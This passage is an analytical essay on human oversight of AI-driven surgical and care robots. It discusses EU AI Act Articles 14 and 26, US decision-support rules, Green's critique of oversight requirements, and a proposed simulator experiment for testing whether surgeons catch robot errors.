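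Clause (b) is probably the weakest of the five, although it is unusual in naming a psychological bias. It covers awareness of automation bias but not resistance to it, and even a 20-hour course did not stop wrong advice from misleading the Pakistani physicians. Read alone, the clause might require little more than a warning in the manual. A stricter reading relies on the word "effectively". If surgeons who have read the warning still accept most wrong incision lines, it is hard to argue that they can oversee the software effectively. The stricter reading seems better, but no court has chosen between the two because the article doesn't apply yet.

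Clause (e) requires the robot to halt in a safe state, so a power switch alone is not enough. The safe state is much like the holding state the robot needs while it waits for a clinician.

All five clauses describe a person who is already watching, and none explicitly requires the robot to call anyone. A robot that never requests help could comply if its surgeon can spot trouble unaided, but Bainbridge's work gives good reason to doubt that surgeons can. The clauses also don't mention patients. A robot that mishandles a refusal of treatment may well violate a fundamental right, so preventing this falls within the article's purpose, but the manufacturer has to work out for itself what the overseer would need in that case.

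The Act is more specific about systems that identify people remotely. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Article 14 has no similar rule for a surgical robot's decisions, such as whether to cut beside the bile duct.

### What the hospital must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the duties of deployers, such as hospitals and home-care services. They must follow the manufacturer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They remain free to organise their own staff and resources.

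"Support" could turn out to be the most important word in that list. Uber's operator in Tempe had training and the authority to brake, but she worked alone and unsupervised. Article 26 doesn't limit how many robots one surgeon may supervise or specify how long she must spend on a decision. California's law on denials of care doesn't set these limits for insurers' doctors either. Under the AI Act, a nurse with two other calls waiting could still argue that her employer had not given her the support she needed.

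Hospitals must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may endanger people, they must suspend it and tell the manufacturer and the authorities. This gives hospitals an incentive not to test their surgeons. A hospital that plants errors and finds that its surgeons accept most of them arguably has a reason to suspend the software, while one that never runs the test can keep using it. Regulators could remove this incentive by making such tests compulsory.

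Hospitals must also keep their Article 12 logs for at least six months, but families may complain later than that. Deployers must tell people when a high-risk system listed in Annex III, such as one used for recruitment, makes or assists decisions about them, but this duty does not cover medical devices as such. A patient's right to know that a robot will operate on her must therefore come from other law, such as the rules on consent.

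### Which robots, and from when

A medical robot counts as high-risk if its AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device rules require an independent body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing expects this to cover the vast majority of AI-enabled devices. The exceptions are products that manufacturers may certify themselves, such as some devices in Class I, the lowest risk class. A robot that cuts tissue is almost certainly covered, but one that only reminds patients to take their tablets may not be.

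The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (8 July 2026) amends the AI Act to narrow its definition of a safety component. AI that serves only convenience or efficiency no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The definition still covers software that decides when to call the surgeon, because a missed call can injure a patient, but probably not software that schedules a robot's cleaning.

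A care robot that isn't a medical device may count as machinery. Under the Omnibus, Article 14 doesn't apply directly to machinery, and the European Commission is required to add matching requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. The list of provisions to carry over includes Article 14 but omits Article 26. The robot's maker would therefore have to allow for oversight, but a home-care service might have no equivalent duty to assign a competent person to do it.

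The Omnibus also postpones the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 12, 14 and 26 will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to medical devices from 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The date for devices had been 2 August 2027.

Many robots will remain exempt after the deadline. If a manufacturer has lawfully sold one unit of a model before then, it can keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A hospital could therefore buy a new robot in 2031 whose manufacturer never had to design it for Article 14. The exemption also gives manufacturers a reason to leave an old design unchanged, even if a better alarm would make it safer.

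Article 14 may never apply to medical robots in full. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where manufacturers can skip parts of the AI Act because product law already protects people equally well. This power covers Article 14 but not Article 26. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed a separate reform of the device rules. According to Taylor Wessing, the reform would make those rules the main framework and apply the AI Act to devices only to a limited extent.

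The industry association MedTech Europe calls that reform the "critical vehicle" for concerns that the Omnibus left unresolved. The TÜV-Verband, which represents Germany's TÜV testing companies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act largely unnoticed. Both associations have a stake in the outcome, since manufacturers pay for assessments and testing companies carry them out. For patients, whether the device rules would include an oversight rule as demanding as Article 14 matters more than which law contains it.

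### The American exemption for decision support

Under the American 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images or signals, it must work from medical information such as a patient's record, it must advise a health professional, and it must let the professional review the basis for its advice independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. Software that reads a drug list and suggests a lower dose could be exempt, but software that draws an incision line on a camera image could not, nor could most of a surgical robot's vision software.

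The FDA's 2022 guidance on this exemption addressed urgency more directly than Article 14 does. The FDA reasoned that automation bias worsens when a clinician has no time to consider other information, so it continued to regulate software for time-critical decisions as a device. It loosened the guidance in January 2026, for instance for software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

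The American exemption and the European article both depend on a clinician who can examine what the machine proposes. The trials in which physicians were given wrong advice suggest that this safeguard is unreliable, because many followed the advice even though they had the facts in front of them.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws and policy documents, including the proposal that became the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. Green's argument against them has five steps:

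1. These policies allow governments to use risky algorithms on condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. The condition protects people only if overseers can tell when the algorithm is wrong and correct it.
3. The great majority of the evidence suggests that they can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore makes faulty algorithms look acceptable without making them safe.
5. It also shifts blame from the leaders and vendors who chose the algorithm to the person operating it.

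Most of the argument depends on step 3. Green cites a study in which London police judged matches from a facial recognition system correct at three times the actual rate. American judges, by contrast, often overrule software that recommends releasing a defendant, but mostly in harmful ways, and they treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explanations of the algorithm's output don't reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice.

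Green also thinks that overseeing an algorithm is close to impossible. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than people do, then ask those people to check its predictions, which is harder than making their own. This argument seems too general, because a surgeon who could never calculate a robot's map of the spine can still check it by touching a bony landmark with a pointer.

For step 4, Green's main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, software that scores defendants' risk of being arrested again. The court worried about errors and bias but relied on judges' discretion to deal with them. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because there is no reason to use the score unless it can improve sentencing,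 which it can do only by changing some sentences. A hospital that defends a robot by promising that the surgeon makes every decision faces a milder version of this problem, since it presumably bought the robot to do some things differently than the surgeon would.

Under some official guidance, a decision counts as fully automated if people agree with the machine too often. Green objects that an algorithm that often needs correcting should be improved or withdrawn. He is right, which is another reason not to judge a surgeon by how often she overrules a robot.

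Step 5 is another example of the moral crumple zone. After a false face match led Detroit police to arrest an innocent man, the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Surgeons may be blamed in the same way. *AI in the OR* (Congdon, 2026) reports that liability for a failed autonomous system remains unresolved, and quotes a surgeon who expects the surgeon to be held responsible.

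### Institutional oversight and its difficulties

Green would keep human oversight of government algorithms, but an agency would first have to justify in a written report why it should use an algorithm at all, with evidence that people can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report before the agency could use the algorithm. For a surgical robot, a regulator and a hospital ethics committee would be better suited to give this approval than a city council.

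In Green's scheme, an algorithm's role should depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. When a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, the algorithm can decide mostly alone, and too much human involvement may make the results worse. Dispensing a routine sachet of tablets fits that description. When a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people should decide, and the algorithm should help only where research shows a benefit. Responding to a patient's refusal of heart medicine needs discretion however good the robot is, so this scheme separates morally salient decisions from uncertain ones better than a confidence score does.

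Kandikatla and Radeljić quote Green's conclusion but prefer to match the type of oversight to the risk, with a person in the loop for riskier systems and on the loop for safer ones. This is easier for a hospital to apply, but it doesn't resolve step 3. Having a surgeon approve every risky plan achieves little if she can't recognise a bad one. They also concede that human review can cause delays in emergencies, which is when some of the riskiest surgical decisions are made.

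A stronger objection to Green's pessimism is that people sometimes oversee machines well. Green himself mentions an evaluation in which child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. In the MASAI trial, radiologists dismissed many of the software's flags and were apparently right to do so in most cases. MASAI still supports Green's remedy, because the researchers found out how well the radiologists did by running a trial.

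Oversight can also serve purposes other than catching errors. A clinician's conversation with a patient who refuses a drug has value even if the robot made no errors. Green's evidence is mostly about the quality of predictions, so it has little bearing on this part of a clinician's job.

The proposal is hardest to defend when a robot is better than surgeons but they can't supervise it effectively. Suppose surgeons working alone injure 3 patients in 1,000, the robot injures 1, and a supervising surgeon prevents a tenth of the robot's injuries. The supervised robot would injure 0.9 in 1,000. If the hospital rejected it because the oversight is ineffective, about two more patients per 1,000 would be injured. For a task that needs little discretion, such as milling bone to an agreed plan, Green's own scheme would let the robot work largely alone. The hospital should then justify the robot by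 its results and not tell patients that the surgeon will catch its mistakes.

### Four conditions, one surgeon

Green's remedy requires some idea of what makes oversight work. Sarah Sterz and colleagues (2024) proposed in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the overseer needs enough causal power over the system and its effects, suitable access to the relevant facts, self-control, and intentions that fit the role.

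Suppose a surgeon is supervising a robot during a gallbladder removal. The robot is about to clip the bile duct, which it has mistaken for the duct it should close. The surgeon has a stop button within reach.

| Condition | What she needs | What the button gives her |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power to change the outcome | A way to stop the clip in time, and to take the instruments afterwards | The stop, if she presses it early enough |
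| Access to the relevant facts | To see which duct the robot is about to clip and realise that it is the wrong one | Nothing |
| Self-control | To be alert enough to act on her own judgement | Nothing, but she may have it anyway |
| Fitting intentions | To want to protect this patient more than to finish the list on time | Nothing, but she probably has them anyway |

A surgeon who has only a stop button still lacks one condition for effective oversight, which is access to the facts. Even if she is rested and conscientious, her self-control and good intentions won't show her what the robot is about to do. She needs to see the anatomy, the robot's next movement and how it has identified each duct, early enough to compare them. The button may even do harm if the hospital concludes from its presence that she is in control.

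The stop button also gives the clinician less power than it appears to. If the robot has already torn an artery, stopping it leaves the patient bleeding until she has effective control of the instruments.

A surgeon's self-control depends partly on the hospital, which decides how long she has to watch an uneventful screen. The hospital also affects her intentions. If her manager counts her interruptions, she has a reason to let the robot continue, and Congdon mentions the concern that hospitals will put patient throughput ahead of surgeons' judgement. Cigna's doctors had the power to reject a denial, but their employer saved money because they signed quickly.

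The conditions help show what the AI Act leaves out. Clauses (a) and (c) of Article 14 are about access to facts, and clauses (d) and (e) are about power. Clause (b) concerns self-control but calls only for awareness. The "support" in Article 26 might include rest breaks and a sensible workload. Neither article mentions the overseer's intentions. A law could hardly require good intentions, but it could forbid hospitals from rewarding surgeons for not intervening.

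### Testing oversight by experiment

An inspector can verify that a stop button exists and that a surgeon has attended a course, but it is much harder to establish whether the surgeon would notice that the robot had picked the wrong duct. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests can't easily deal with Article 14, because effective oversight depends on factors such as the overseer's awareness of automation bias and understanding of the system's limits. Testing the machine alone won't reveal these, because they depend on the person using it.

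Green proposes experiments in stages. Developers would first watch laypeople use the algorithm in a laboratory, which is quick and cheap, and then test the professionals who would use it in practice. The agency would adopt the algorithm only if the results suggested that people could oversee it and that decisions would improve. It would then keep monitoring how people use the algorithm, since this can change over time. For a surgical robot, tests with laypeople could help to find a confusing alarm but couldn't show whether surgeons would recognise a bile duct.

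For the robot, the professional stage could use a simulator with deliberately inserted errors. To show with 95% confidence that surgeons stop at least 90% of the robot's dangerous mistakes, a regulator would need to see them stop 29 out of 29. Surgeons who stopped exactly 90% would have a 4.7% chance of achieving that by luck. A test that allowed one miss would need 46 mistakes. The mistakes should be spread over many surgeons, since 29 successes by one expert would show little about how other surgeons would do.

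A surgeon who knows that every run contains a mistake will watch far more closely than usual, so most runs should be free of mistakes. If one run in 50 contains a mistake, the test needs 1,450 runs. At ten minutes each, they would take about 240 hours, or eight hours for each of 30 surgeons. That is a lot of surgeons' time, but paying for it would cost little compared with developing a robot, and hospitals that buy the same model could share the results. A robot on sale would probably make mistakes far less often than once in 50 runs, so the test would still somewhat overstate how well surgeons catch mistakes in ordinary use.

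The experiment should also include surgeons operating without the robot and the robot operating without a surgeon. Comparing the supervised robot with the robot alone shows how much the supervision adds, while comparing it with surgeons alone shows whether patients are better off with the robot at all. The supervised robot could do well in one comparison and badly in the other, so a manufacturer that reported only the favourable result could make useless supervision look effective. A significant software update would call for at least a smaller repeat of the test, because surgeons who have learned to spot the old version's mistakes may not recognise the new version's.
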